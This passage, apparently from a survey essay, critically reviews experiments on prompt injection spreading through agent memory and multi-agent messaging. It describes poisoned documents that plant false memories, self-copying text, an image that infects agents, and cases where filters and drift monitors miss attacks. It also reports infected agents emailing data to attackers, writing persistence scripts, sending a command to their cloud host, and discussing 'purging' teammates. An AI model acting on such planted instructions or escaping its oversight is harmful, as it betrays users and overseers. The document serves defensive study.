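| Where the instruction was | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
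|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page, then memory, then a second agent | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Web page or database result | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Tool result asking for higher privileges first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

The two-agent relay, in which agent B works from agent A's summary of a poisoned page, gives the most information about spread. Agent A saw the marker in every run. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the marker then passed through all the remaining stages in every run. GPT-5-mini saved the marker in 3 of 20 runs, and it reached execution in all three. Neither Claude model saved it in any of 20 runs.

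Across the five models, the marker reached memory in 19 runs, and in all 19 it ended up in an outgoing call. So each attack succeeded or failed when agent A wrote its summary. A final success rate would have ranked the models in the same order, but it would not have shown whether the Claude agents kept the instruction out of memory or stored it but did not follow it.

Wang's overall rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 53% combines total failure in three scenarios with complete resistance to the request for higher privileges. Wang thinks that request failed because it looked openly hostile. Fewer runs of that scenario would have raised the overall rate without any change in the model's behavior. Wang writes in the abstract that GPT-4o-mini "propagates at 53%", but the model passed on every injection in the relay.

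### One model, two channels

DeepSeek followed the instruction in all eight runs in which it arrived in a tool result, but in none of the 24 in which it was already in memory. A test of memory alone would therefore have given the model a perfect score. The memory result held up in three batches of runs over 17 days. Wang suggests that DeepSeek gives more weight to live tool results than to stored records, though its behaviour alone can't confirm this.

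*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) supports the general point with a much larger experiment. It tested 13 models on AgentDojo, with identical text placed either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description.

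When the text moved between channels, 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) swapped places in the ranking. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a model's rank on one channel barely predicted its rank on the other. Still, testing tool outputs alone missed no large weakness in most models, understating the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The average gap was 9.1 points, mostly because of a few models, especially Gemini 3 Flash.

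### Between reading and acting

The logs also show how long a defender has to step in. GPT-4o-mini usually acted on the attacker's instruction one step after reading it, and never took more than two. DeepSeek usually took two or three steps but sometimes as many as 12, finishing the user's entire task first. A monitor that watches only the first two steps after the agent reads the instruction would catch GPT-4o-mini acting on it but miss those late DeepSeek runs.

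Wang looked for a warning sign in that interval by measuring how far each step drifted from the user's request. The measure compares the words in the step with those in the request, giving rare words more weight. It runs from zero, for the same words in the same proportions, to one, for no words in common. With GPT-4o-mini and an instruction already in memory, the first step scored 0.563 in clean runs and 0.571 in attacked ones, and the second scored 0.714 and 0.747. The third step occurred only in attacked runs and scored 0.868. That step was the email to the attacker, so the signal was clear only after the email had been sent.

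A classifier trained on 21 features of each run, including drift, initially scored better but did not generalise to new scenarios. Its first AUC was 0.853, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen harmful run above a harmless one about 85% of the time, but this score partly reflected which model produced each run. When Wang tested the classifier on a scenario left out of training, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Counting emails was simpler and perhaps more useful. GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 emails per run when compromised and 0.57 in clean runs.

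In models that reason before they act, the decision to obey may not exist yet when the agent reads the injection. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step at which the agent first saw the planted text and then restarted the agent several times from that exact point. If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ is the overall share of runs in which it obeys, the share of the variation already settled at the moment of reading is:

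V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ × (1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if the agent always obeys from half the starting points and never from the others, because the starting point then determines whether it obeys. V is 0 if the agent obeys half the time from every starting point. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with reasoning switched off and 0.62 with it on, so with reasoning on, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had read the injection.

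Turning on reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made individual runs less consistent. With reasoning on, two runs of the same case disagreed up to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Averages over hundreds of cases can still be reliable with that much noise, but a claim about where one particular injection stopped is unreliable unless the run is repeated.

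### Claude as writer and as reader

Since the Claude models never saved the instruction when they wrote the summary, Wang tested Claude Haiku in the second step instead. GPT-4o-mini read a poisoned PDF and wrote to memory, then Claude Haiku read the memory and sent the email. The marker reached the email in two of three runs (67%), but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from 21% to 94%.

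In the text experiments, Claude Haiku read poisoned memory in 20 runs and never acted on the instruction. This counts against Wang's conclusion that Claude's defence works when it writes but not when it reads. The attack did succeed in two of the three relay runs. If the two setups were equally risky, the chance that both successes among the 23 runs would fall in the relay runs is 3/253, or about 1%. So the setups probably did differ in risk, but not simply because of reading versus writing, since Claude read poisoned memory in both.

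Unlike the text runs, the relay runs used a PDF as the source and a note from another agent, which GPT-4o-mini had put into its own words. The note's wording seems to matter. GPT-4o-mini ignored the visible PDF instruction when another GPT-4o-mini had written the note, but obeyed it in all three runs when DeepSeek had written it. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini softened it. Running Claude Haiku on notes by different writers would be an easy way to find out more.

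Wang recommends using a model like Claude wherever one agent writes something that another will read, and measuring the share of injections that the model strips out. The April 2026 abstract goes further, saying that routing writes through a verified model "eliminates propagation". The main evidence is 40 relay runs of one summarising task, plus a handful with PDFs. A summariser has good reason to leave out a blunt command unrelated to the page, but not a wrong date or an altered sum of money, which is the kind of change that Gong and colleagues got newer models to accept. Claude Haiku 4.5 was never compromised in Wang's 80 text runs, but *INFUSE* found it compromised in 8.4% of a wider set.

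### A filter that failed and then worked

Wang also tested three defences on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek: a keyword filter on memory writes, a second model that inspected the agent's outgoing queries, and tags around tool results to mark them as documents. For instructions planted in web text, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with each defence alone and with all three together.

According to Wang, each defence guarded a different channel from the one the attack used. This explains why the second model failed, since it checked what the agent sent out and the injection was coming in. It doesn't explain why the tags failed, because they surrounded tool results and the injection was in one. Wang points out that an attacker can bypass the filter by placing a record directly in memory, but in the relay agent A itself wrote the planted text to memory, and the filter should have caught it then.

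The same filter worked on PDFs. DeepSeek obeyed the instruction in all six runs without the filter and in none of the six with it. Wang presents this as extending the result from the text experiments, although the filter blocked nothing in those. Perhaps the planted text in the PDFs contained the filter's keywords and the web text didn't. If so, both results depend on the filter's word list, and we can learn little from them about memory filters in general.

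### How solid the numbers are

Every scenario in *Kill-Chain Canaries* uses the same kind of task, summarising something and emailing the result, and all five models are older than most of those that Gong and colleagues tested. The groups are small, with 8 to 36 runs for most text scenarios and usually three for PDFs. Wang ran everything at temperature zero, so the models always chose the most likely next word. Repeats of one scenario are therefore closer to copies than to fresh samples. The confidence intervals treat these repeats as independent, so they are too narrow to be a guide to other tasks.

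The counts are also inconsistent. The figures by scenario cover 412 undefended attacks, 16 fewer than the stated total, and add up to 49 compromised runs, while the overall rates imply 53. Wang reports inspecting "all 22 compromised text-surface runs" by hand, but those 22 probably come from a subset of 192 runs that Wang used to check another method.

The inspection was meant to catch false alarms. If an agent refused the instruction but quoted the marker in an outgoing message to explain why, the logger would record the refusal as an execution. It would do the same if the agent copied the whole planted paragraph into its report to the supervisor and sent nothing to the attacker. Wang found no such false alarms among the 22 runs inspected, but at least 27 other compromised runs apparently went unchecked.

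Two of the headline claims are overstated. Wang writes in the latest abstract that Claude blocked all injections at the memory-write stage, and cites 164 runs without a successful attack, but only 40 of those runs were relays in which Claude had to write a poisoned page into memory. Wang also says that hidden white text in PDFs matches or exceeds visible text. DeepSeek obeyed both every time, so the evidence for "exceeds" comes only from GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed the hidden text in one run of three and the visible text in none.

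The large differences hold despite these caveats. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek saved the instruction in all 16 of their relay runs, while the Claude models saved it in none of their 40, and no plausible miscount would eliminate that difference. The comparison still covers only these models on this task.

### When the wording changes

A canary is a marker string, and the logger can't detect an injected instruction that an agent passes on without it. If agent A writes in its summary that summaries should also go to a certain outside address, but leaves out the marker, the logger records that the injection stopped at the summary. Agent B may still follow the instruction and send the email, which the logger also won't detect if the email doesn't contain the marker.

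String matching also counts some failed attacks as successes. In one experiment in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), two attacks appeared to succeed 39% and 7% of the time. The difference came from how often the model quoted each planted text, almost always to say it was ignoring it.

Text similarity may help track a paraphrased instruction, because a paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested this with chains of three email agents. The planted instruction was to do a small sum with a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each agent received a new number, so an agent that merely copied the previous answer would get the sum wrong. Xiao counted the first agent's reply as still carrying the instruction only if the next two agents both did the sum correctly with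 their own numbers.

With GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 replies passed this test. In one of the 19, the first agent handed on the procedure without doing the sum itself. A public detector based on text similarity missed 8 of the 19. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, including all 30 in which the agent correctly quoted or reused a text at the user's request. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms to 15, but the detector caught only one of the 19.

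Xiao's own test doesn't depend on wording, which makes it a better standard for judging other methods. However, it takes more computation because two more agents must read every reply, and passing shows only that the instruction worked on those two agents. None of the 72 replies from GPT-6.1 Sol passed, but each chain used the same model throughout, so a more compliant model might have acted on some of them.

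Other researchers look at what the agent has stored. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that spread from agent to agent. A model judge reads the agent's files and decides whether they contain the planted idea and whether that would be enough to make the agent spread it when it next starts up. Unlike a string search, a judge can recognise a paraphrase. The experimenters then wipe the agent's conversation, so anything it passes on afterwards must have come from the files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also uses a judge to tell goal infection from full infection.

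Judges make mistakes, though. Gong and colleagues' judge agreed with the majority view of three human experts on 91 to 93% of the runs they checked. That is good enough when infections are common, but when they are rare, most of the notes a judge flags can be clean. For example, if 20 of 1,000 saved notes carry an injection and the judge is wrong 8% of the time in either direction, it will flag about 18 infected notes and 78 clean ones.

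Researchers can use paired runs to detect an input's effect without having to recognise its wording. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), which studies how agents use conflicting memories, starts two runs from the same state, one with the memory and one without, and looks at where the agent's actions diverge and whether it later recovers. Any lasting difference is then an effect of the memory, unless it comes from the randomness that Jia and colleagues measured. Two runs of a reasoning agent can diverge even without the memory, so each pair needs repeating.

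*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends using a fresh marker together with a test of the recipient's behaviour. If the marker arrives but the behaviour doesn't change, the channel is open but this recipient resisted. If the behaviour changes but no marker arrives, the instruction was probably reworded on the way, and a test that used only the marker would have recorded the run as safe.

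## Experiments on poisoned memory: from one session to a later action

A planted instruction in an agent's memory does nothing until a later session brings it back. First an agent has to read the planted content and save it. Then, in the later session, the memory system has to retrieve the note and the agent has to act on it. The chance of all this happening is a product:

Pr(harm) = Pr(read) × Pr(saved | read) × Pr(retrieved | saved) × Pr(acted on | retrieved)

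The bar means "given that", so each factor counts only the cases that got through the link before it.

The first attacks on stored records skipped part of this chain. According to *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), AgentPoison (2024) inserted malicious records directly into an agent's memory, while MINJA (2025) used queries to get the agent to save them. Newer benchmarks mostly start with an outside document or email, so they can also measure whether the agent saves the malicious content to memory.

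### From a document to a false memory

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured every link after the first. The attacker can alter one document that a user will share with an assistant, but can't see the memory, the system prompt or the later conversation. The altered document gets the assistant to save an invented fact about the user, such as a favourite brand or a habit of uploading exported files to a certain address. In a later conversation, the assistant may treat the invented fact as something the user told it.

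The tests covered 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and a dozen other kinds of text. The false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details in 500 pairings, and what an agent should do with its tools in the other 200. The tests also compared two ways of saving memories. In some products, including ChatGPT, the assistant calls a memory tool itself. In others, such as Mem0, a separate manager model processes the conversation and selects what to keep. The table shows how often the saved note kept the attacker's meaning, in percent.

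| Model | Personal facts, assistant saves | Personal facts, manager saves | Agent actions, assistant saves | Agent actions, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

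Using a separate model as the manager lowered every rate, because the assistant first had to include the false fact in its reply and the manager then had to select it to keep.

Pulipaka and colleagues got these rates with a prepared attack, using an automated search to find wording that worked on other models and then reusing it across all the documents. With a simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.5 saved the false personal facts in only 4.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none, but DeepSeek still saved them in 79.0%. The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-5.5's rate dropped when the researchers gave it the document formatting and memory instructions of a Claude-style or Gemini-style product.

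This may explain an apparent conflict with *Bad Memory*, which reports that outside content rarely got the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files. Those attempts were part of an initial exploration, and plain attacks often failed in *Hidden in Memory* as well. A coding agent also loads some of its memory files as standing instructions at the start of each session, and it may guard them more closely than a list of facts about its user. Because the attempts rarely worked, the *Bad Memory* experimenters planted the attack text in the files by hand. The text then influenced both current and later sessions, at rates that varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal.

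When they didn't save the false memory, most models also didn't mention it. GPT-5.5 ignored the planted text without comment in 97% of the cases where it didn't save a false memory about the user's preferences or beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of such cases, and in 61% when the false memory concerned an agent's actions. Ignoring the text silently protects the assistant's own memory, but the user still has a poisoned document and no reason to stop sharing it.

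Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on live websites. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT and 24 of 25 on Claude. This shows that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but it doesn't estimate the success rate there, because they picked attacks that had already worked.

### Whether the memory comes back

A memory store can hold far more than fits comfortably into one prompt, so many systems load only a selection. Pulipaka and colleagues compared three designs. The simplest puts every saved note into the context, which makes retrieval certain. In the second, a separate model called a managing agent reads all the notes and picks those useful for the current request. The third uses semantic search, which turns the request and each note into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then returns the k notes closest to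 the request. For this test, the store held 40 to 60 notes, and k was 5 or 15.

Each trial began a new conversation without the poisoned document. Half of the requests were related in topic to the false memory and half were not. The managing agent retrieved the false memory for 90 to 98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it retrieved 3 to 8% of the false personal facts and 13 to 18% of the false instructions about actions.

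Semantic search, by contrast, always returns k notes, however poorly they match. With k at 15, it returned false personal facts for 34 to 44% of unrelated requests. Cutting k to 5 reduced that to 3 to 6%. But even with k at 5, it returned the notes about agent actions for 98 to 99% of unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues say this is because requests to an agent resemble operational instructions in general. The harmless notes in the store may also matter. If they were mostly personal facts, the one note about handling files or servers would be the closest match to almost any work request, and a store full of ordinary work notes might give a lower figure.

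### Multiplying the links

When the false memory was in context and the request was related to it, agents acted on it in 60% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Hidden in Memory* calls these retrieval rates in its introduction, but they measure how often agents acted on the memory after it was retrieved. They also exclude the half of requests that were unrelated to the memory, where agents acted on it in 6 to 17% of trials.

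Counts for GPT-5.5 show how the links combine. Each row starts with 100 poisoned documents carrying a false memory about agent actions.

| Later request and memory design | Saved | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, managing agent | 79 | 78 | 65 |
| Unrelated, managing agent | 85 | 17 | 2 |
| Unrelated, everything in context | 85 | 85 | 11 |

In the second row, the agent saved 85% of the false memories, the manager retrieved 20% of those, and the agent acted on 12% of what it retrieved:

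0.85 × 0.20 × 0.118 = 0.02

With a write rate of 85%, harm occurred in 2% of cases. The managing agent reduced harm only when the request was unrelated. For related requests, the harm rate was 65% with the agent and 62% with everything in context.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped most of the attacks at a different step, when memories were saved. On related requests, it saved only 3 of 100 false memories about actions, but the manager retrieved all three and the agent acted on all three. An experiment that began with the memory already planted would therefore miss nearly all of this model's protection.

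The 2% is also a rate per request, and a saved memory stays for the next one. GPT-5.5 acted on 2 of the 85 memories it had saved, or 2.4%. If every unrelated request carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one harmful action would reach 51% after 30 requests:

1 − (1 − 2/85)^30 = 0.51

Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and similar requests would probably succeed or fail together. Still, if nobody removes the poisoned memory, the risk grows with use.

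An attacker can also choose a memory that will become relevant sooner or later. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an agent reads a planted email and saves its content. The memory has no effect until the user discusses money, health, tax, legal matters or identity in another session. It is then meant to make the agent send the user's personal information to the attacker. Because that session closely matches the memory, even though it has nothing to do with the email, the high rates for related requests are a better guide to this attack than the rates for unrelated ones.

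None of these experiments measures Pr(read), because the researchers give the agent the poisoned document, so the results don't show how often poisoned content enters an agent's memory in real use. If one shared document in 10,000 were poisoned, a 65% success rate would mean 65 harmful actions per million documents. If one in 100 were poisoned, it would mean 6,500. The researchers also chose to split requests evenly between those related to the attacker's topic and those unrelated to it, but real users may return to that topic rarely or every day.

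### When the later task fits the memory

Two other benchmarks use later tasks to which the poisoned memory naturally applies. In one *MemHarmBench* case, an imported note tells the agent to name a different recipient in future expense summaries. The experimenters remove the note and ask for a summary in a new session. They ran each of 192 such cases three times on each of four systems, which paired the agent programs OpenClaw and Claude Code with the models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

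The agents kept the planted rule in 75 to 92% of runs. They followed it in 59 to 76% of the runs where they kept it, or 49 to 63% of all runs. On average across the four systems, the agent adopted the attacker's choice and also completed the user's task, with nothing visibly odd, in 56% of the runs where it kept the rule.

The user's first task asked the agent to adopt the workflow rules in the file, and the experimenters asked once more if the agent hadn't kept them, so the write rate here doesn't show how often an agent would save such rules unprompted. Under He and colleagues' definition, some of these cases might not count as injections, since the user told the agent to take its rules from the file.

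Wang and colleagues also tested whether the effect fades by giving Claude Code unrelated work between the two sessions. Among runs that had kept the rule at first, adoption fell after four intervening sessions from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. With each model, nine cases stopped following the rule and three began to, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Age may matter more in memory stores that discard old notes. According to *Bad Memory*, *Zombie Agents* (2026) examines attacks that persist both in memory that keeps only a recent window and in memory that the agent searches.

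*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent program, memory store and model. It counted an attack as completed only if a simulated outside service recorded the harmful result, such as a message sent to the wrong party. On average, the malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, the agent recalled it in 76.1% and adopted it in 53.7%, and the attack was completed in 50.3%. Agents recalled roughly nine in ten of the stored memories and adopted about seven in ten of those they recalled, which was the largest drop between stages.

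Chen and colleagues planted some of the memories through direct instructions in a session, so an attacker who can only supply a document might not reach 84.2%. In a smart-home case, an instruction in an ordinary user interaction set a rule to share device data with an after-sales group without asking again.

### What a condensed note leaves out

Memory systems usually condense a conversation into short notes, a step called consolidation. The notes can omit conditions attached to the original statement. Chen and colleagues give the example of an attacker's document that describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the date. In July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account because the procedure now looks permanent.

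The source of a statement can disappear in the same way. To measure this, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle. The user states it in one history, while in the other it comes from an outside report, a tool or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never confirms it. A later task would use the claim to update the user's profile, which the agent should do only if the user stated it. If both histories produce the same note, the agent can't tell whether the user did.

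Across seven sets of memory-writing instructions and seven models, the systems left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims. They saved 8.2% in a form that preserved the limits of the source. The remaining 17.8%, about two-thirds of the claims saved, implied more authority than the source had. Some of the best scores came from omitting claims. For example, GPT-5.5 with one set of instructions, adapted from Mem0, never overstated a source's authority because it saved none of the 350 claims.

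When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the share saved with too much authority rose to 55.8%, again two-thirds of what the models saved. That share fell to 9.9% when the researchers also told the models to record who made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it. The added instruction made the models drop hardly any claims, so they could usually preserve the source when told to.

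When a note did not include its source, models carried out the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases and the authorised one in 49.4%, so they were not distinguishing between the two. Naming the source in the note's text lowered the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%, while a separate label specifying what the note could authorise lowered it to 5.8%. The later request always left out a value the agent needed, which encouraged the agent to use the memory. A request that supplied the value would be an easier test.

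In a complete run from conversation to action, with Gemini 3.1 Pro both writing the notes and acting on them, the system saved 139 of the 350 unconfirmed claims and acted on 59 of those:

139/350 × 59/139 = 16.9%

When another model assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell to zero, while authorised ones stayed at 40% of cases. The claims didn't need to include an instruction to save them, so an attacker may sometimes only need to state something plausible where an agent will read it.

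### Following a bad memory through one run

A memory can be wrong without any attacker, for example if a website has changed since the agent last used it. *The Compliance Trap* tests conflicting memories of this general kind with paired runs, one with a memory and one without. Both runs use the same seed, and the models always choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the random variation between the runs.

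The design separates entry (whether the memory changes the first action it could affect), propagation (whether the change continues through later steps) and recovery (whether the agent gets back to a correct path). To test these phases, the experimenters let the agent see the memory at the first step only, at every step, or only from the third step on. Comparing the first two schedules shows how much repeated exposure adds to the effect. The last schedule tests whether a memory can still redirect an agent that has already started its task, so it tests recovery only indirectly.

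On 77 web tasks, five models followed the bad advice at the first step in 63 to 72% of cases. To measure the cost, the study takes only the tasks on which a model complied and averages the difference between the paired runs:

Damage = average of (success without the memory − success with it)

Each task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Success on those tasks fell from 49.0% to 23.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 23.4% to 21.3% for the small Gemma-4-E4B. Showing the memory at every step did 2.4 times as much damage to Qwen3.5-27B's performance as showing it once. Showing it at every step is closest to ordinary use, because an agent normally keeps a loaded memory in its context.

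The study concludes that stronger agents suffer larger absolute damage, and its second experiment suggests this is because they succeed more often to begin with. The earlier 77 tasks were ones on which memory had already changed a Qwen model's result, which could exaggerate the effect for Qwen models, so the experimenters built 231 new tasks without selecting them by outcome. Bad memories reduced success by 9.5 percentage points for the weakest of four models and 26.0 points for the strongest. Without memory, these two models succeeded on only 10.8% and 32.9% of tasks, so they lost 88% and 79% of their successes. A memory from an unrelated task changed success by less than three points in either direction, so extra text alone did not cause the harm.

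Recovery is harder to interpret. On the 77 tasks, when a persistent bad memory had diverted a run, the Qwen models returned to the path of the no-memory run only about 13% of the time, compared with 31 to 32% for two Gemma models. On the new tasks, agents resumed similar actions in 45 to 61% of runs but often still failed, because they had already submitted the wrong form or closed the wrong window. Returning to the no-memory path is also a weak standard for recovery when that path usually ended in failure.

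These results apply to the last step of a memory attack, when the agent acts on what it remembers, because the experimenters put the memory in front of the agent themselves. The results suggest that an agent's later good behaviour protects little if its first wrong step can't be undone.

### Repairing a poisoned memory

*MemSecBench* provides the main evidence on repair. After the malicious content had entered memory, Chen and colleagues made two copies of that state. They used one to test whether the agent would take harmful actions. In the other, they gave the agent a neutral clean-up request that was the same in every case and didn't identify the bad memory. They counted a repair as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept the meaning of every harmless memory that the case required.

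On average, agents dealt with the malicious content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but preserved all the required harmless memories in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. Many damaging clean-ups, including one that erased everything, would therefore have passed a test that checked only for the bad memory.

Even with the same memory store, A-MEM, repair succeeded in 88 to 93% of cases when the agent program was OpenClaw and in 21 to 49% when it was Hermes, depending on the model. Resistance to attack and ease of repair were also largely unrelated. With OpenClaw and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, switching from the built-in memory to A-MEM reduced completed attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised successful repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, so small differences mean little, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 40 points or more.

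The repair test also assumes that someone asks for a clean-up, but a user who received a complete, normal-looking expense summary would have no reason to ask for one. The two copies were also separate, so the agent cleaned a memory that it had not yet acted on. In real use, deleting the original memory would not undo anything the agent had already done because of it, such as sending the harmful message, saving further notes based on the false memory, or writing it into a document that another person's assistant has read.

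## Experiments on messages between agents in simulated networks

An agent can also pass an injected instruction directly to another agent in a message. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations, where they choose which agents talk to each other, inject the first instruction themselves and can read every message afterwards.

### Self-copying text and a travelling image

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested planted text with instructions for each agent that read it to abandon its own job, carry out a task for the attacker and repeat the whole text in its output, so that the next agent would read it too. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo and worked in sequence. The first read an email, PDF or web page, and the others planned, summarised and edited the answer. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari used a plain injection, which got the first agent to pass on the attacker's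 request but contained no instruction for later agents to repeat it.

When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying text succeeded about 14% more often than the plain injection with GPT-4o and about three times as often with GPT-3.5. These attacks were designed to produce a scam, a malicious link or false content. Success fell by about 20% when each agent saw only part of the history, because one agent that left the text out could stop it from spreading. Under this condition, the plain injection rarely got past the second agent.

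To steal data, one agent had to fetch records and another had to write code to send them out. When more than three agents shared a full history, the plain injection did this better than the self-copying text, by an average of 8%. Lee and Tiwari think that having to copy the text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

More attacks failed against GPT-3.5 than against GPT-4o, but GPT-3.5 had ignored the self-copying text in only 9% of its failed attacks, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 more often garbled the text or did nothing. Evtimov and colleagues described similar behavior in web agents as "security by incompetence".

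In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a small town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and infected one of them by overriding its instructions. The infection took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10, 6.3 turns in a town of 20 and about 11 in a town of 50. The number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off.

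Lee and Tiwari conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger groups, because the number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents. But that would happen with anything that multiplies. If the number of infected agents doubled every turn, a town five times as large would need only two or three more turns, whereas the 50-agent town needed six more than the 10-agent town.

The spread also depended on memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, and the software gave priority to those the model had rated as important. GPT-4o rated the planted text's importance at 1.94 out of 10 on average, and at that rating the infection died out after three turns. The growth figures above come from a version that also got the model to rate it 10.

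In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an image between agents instead of text. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that can read images, and each agent kept an album of up to ten pictures. The agents chatted in random pairs, as in the later study by Ma and colleagues. In each pair, one agent asked a question and sent a picture chosen from its album, and the other answered and saved a copy of the picture. Gu and colleagues altered one picture so that the asking agent would choose it whatever the topic and both agents would then produce a harmful sentence.

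They put this picture in the album of one agent out of 256. The share of agents that had produced the sentence at least once was 23% after 8 rounds, 94% after 16 and 99.6% after 24. Ordinary injections, whether in text or written inside a picture, infected no agents. Very small albums slowed the spread because newer pictures soon pushed the altered one out. With one version of the picture, cutting the album from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents producing the sentence in round 16 from 78% to 54%. Cutting it to six instead raised the share to 88%, probably because the altered picture had fewer others to compete with.

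Gu and colleagues are best known for a simulation of one million agents, in which nearly all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. Their opening figure describes this infection as starting with one agent, but to save computing costs they put the picture in 1,024 albums. Only askers pass it on, so the number of carriers grows by about half per round at most. Getting from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds:

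1.5^17 ≈ 985

A single infected agent would therefore need about 44 to 48 rounds to infect a million others. That is still fast, and the number of rounds would still grow only logarithmically with the population.

In some failed runs where Gu and colleagues had altered the picture less, it kept moving rapidly from album to album, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. Some produced close variants, which the scoring didn't count. The outbreak would therefore have appeared to grow if measured by carriers and to fade if measured by harmful sentences.

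The software in *Agent Smith* copied the picture exactly, so no agent had to agree to pass it on. When agents pass on text in their own words, it can change at every step, and each agent can refuse to send it.

### A team of six coding agents

*Mind Viruses* studies ideas that spread because agents persuade one another in ordinary messages. In its first test, six agents shared a coding project for 30 turns each. Five could take tasks from a queue, edit files, run commands, send messages and write to a memory file. The sixth had only a messaging tool, and its system prompt gave it a belief and a drive to spread that belief. At the end, the other five received an automated warning that their context was about to be wiped, and they had one more turn to save what mattered to them.

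Two of the beliefs, that whales need protection and that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, were mostly benign. The other two were that AI should dominate humans and that one country (China, the United States or Germany) should dominate the world. A model judge scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. For the whale belief, a 3 required the agent to have added its own arguments or plans. An agent that retold a whale story and asked others to pass it on scored 1, so the test could miss agents that relayed the message without adopting it.

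The benign beliefs spread in most of the models tested. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek showed no infection with the AI welfare belief, apparently because it failed to write to its memory file, so this result isn't evidence of resistance.

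These results come from a layout in which the starting agent could message all five others. In a second layout, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Infection was much rarer in that layout because the message usually failed at the second hop. The choice of starting prompts may be part of the reason. The experimenters had a language model revise the prompts over several generations and kept those that spread best in the first layout, where a message could reach every agent in one hop.

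In one of 20 trials of the AI supremacy belief with Gemini 3 Flash, infected agents went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted them. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Agents more often wrote scripts to spread the text to other files or to make it reappear whenever someone opened a terminal. They also commonly discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not adopted the belief, including in conversations that did not involve the starting agent.

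### One pair at a time

In the team test, the starting agent did much of the spreading itself, so the test gave little evidence about whether newly infected agents would infect others. The second test in *Mind Viruses* therefore used a chain of separate meetings. An infected agent met a clean one, and they could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the newly infected agent's conversation, kept only its files, and paired it with a new clean agent.

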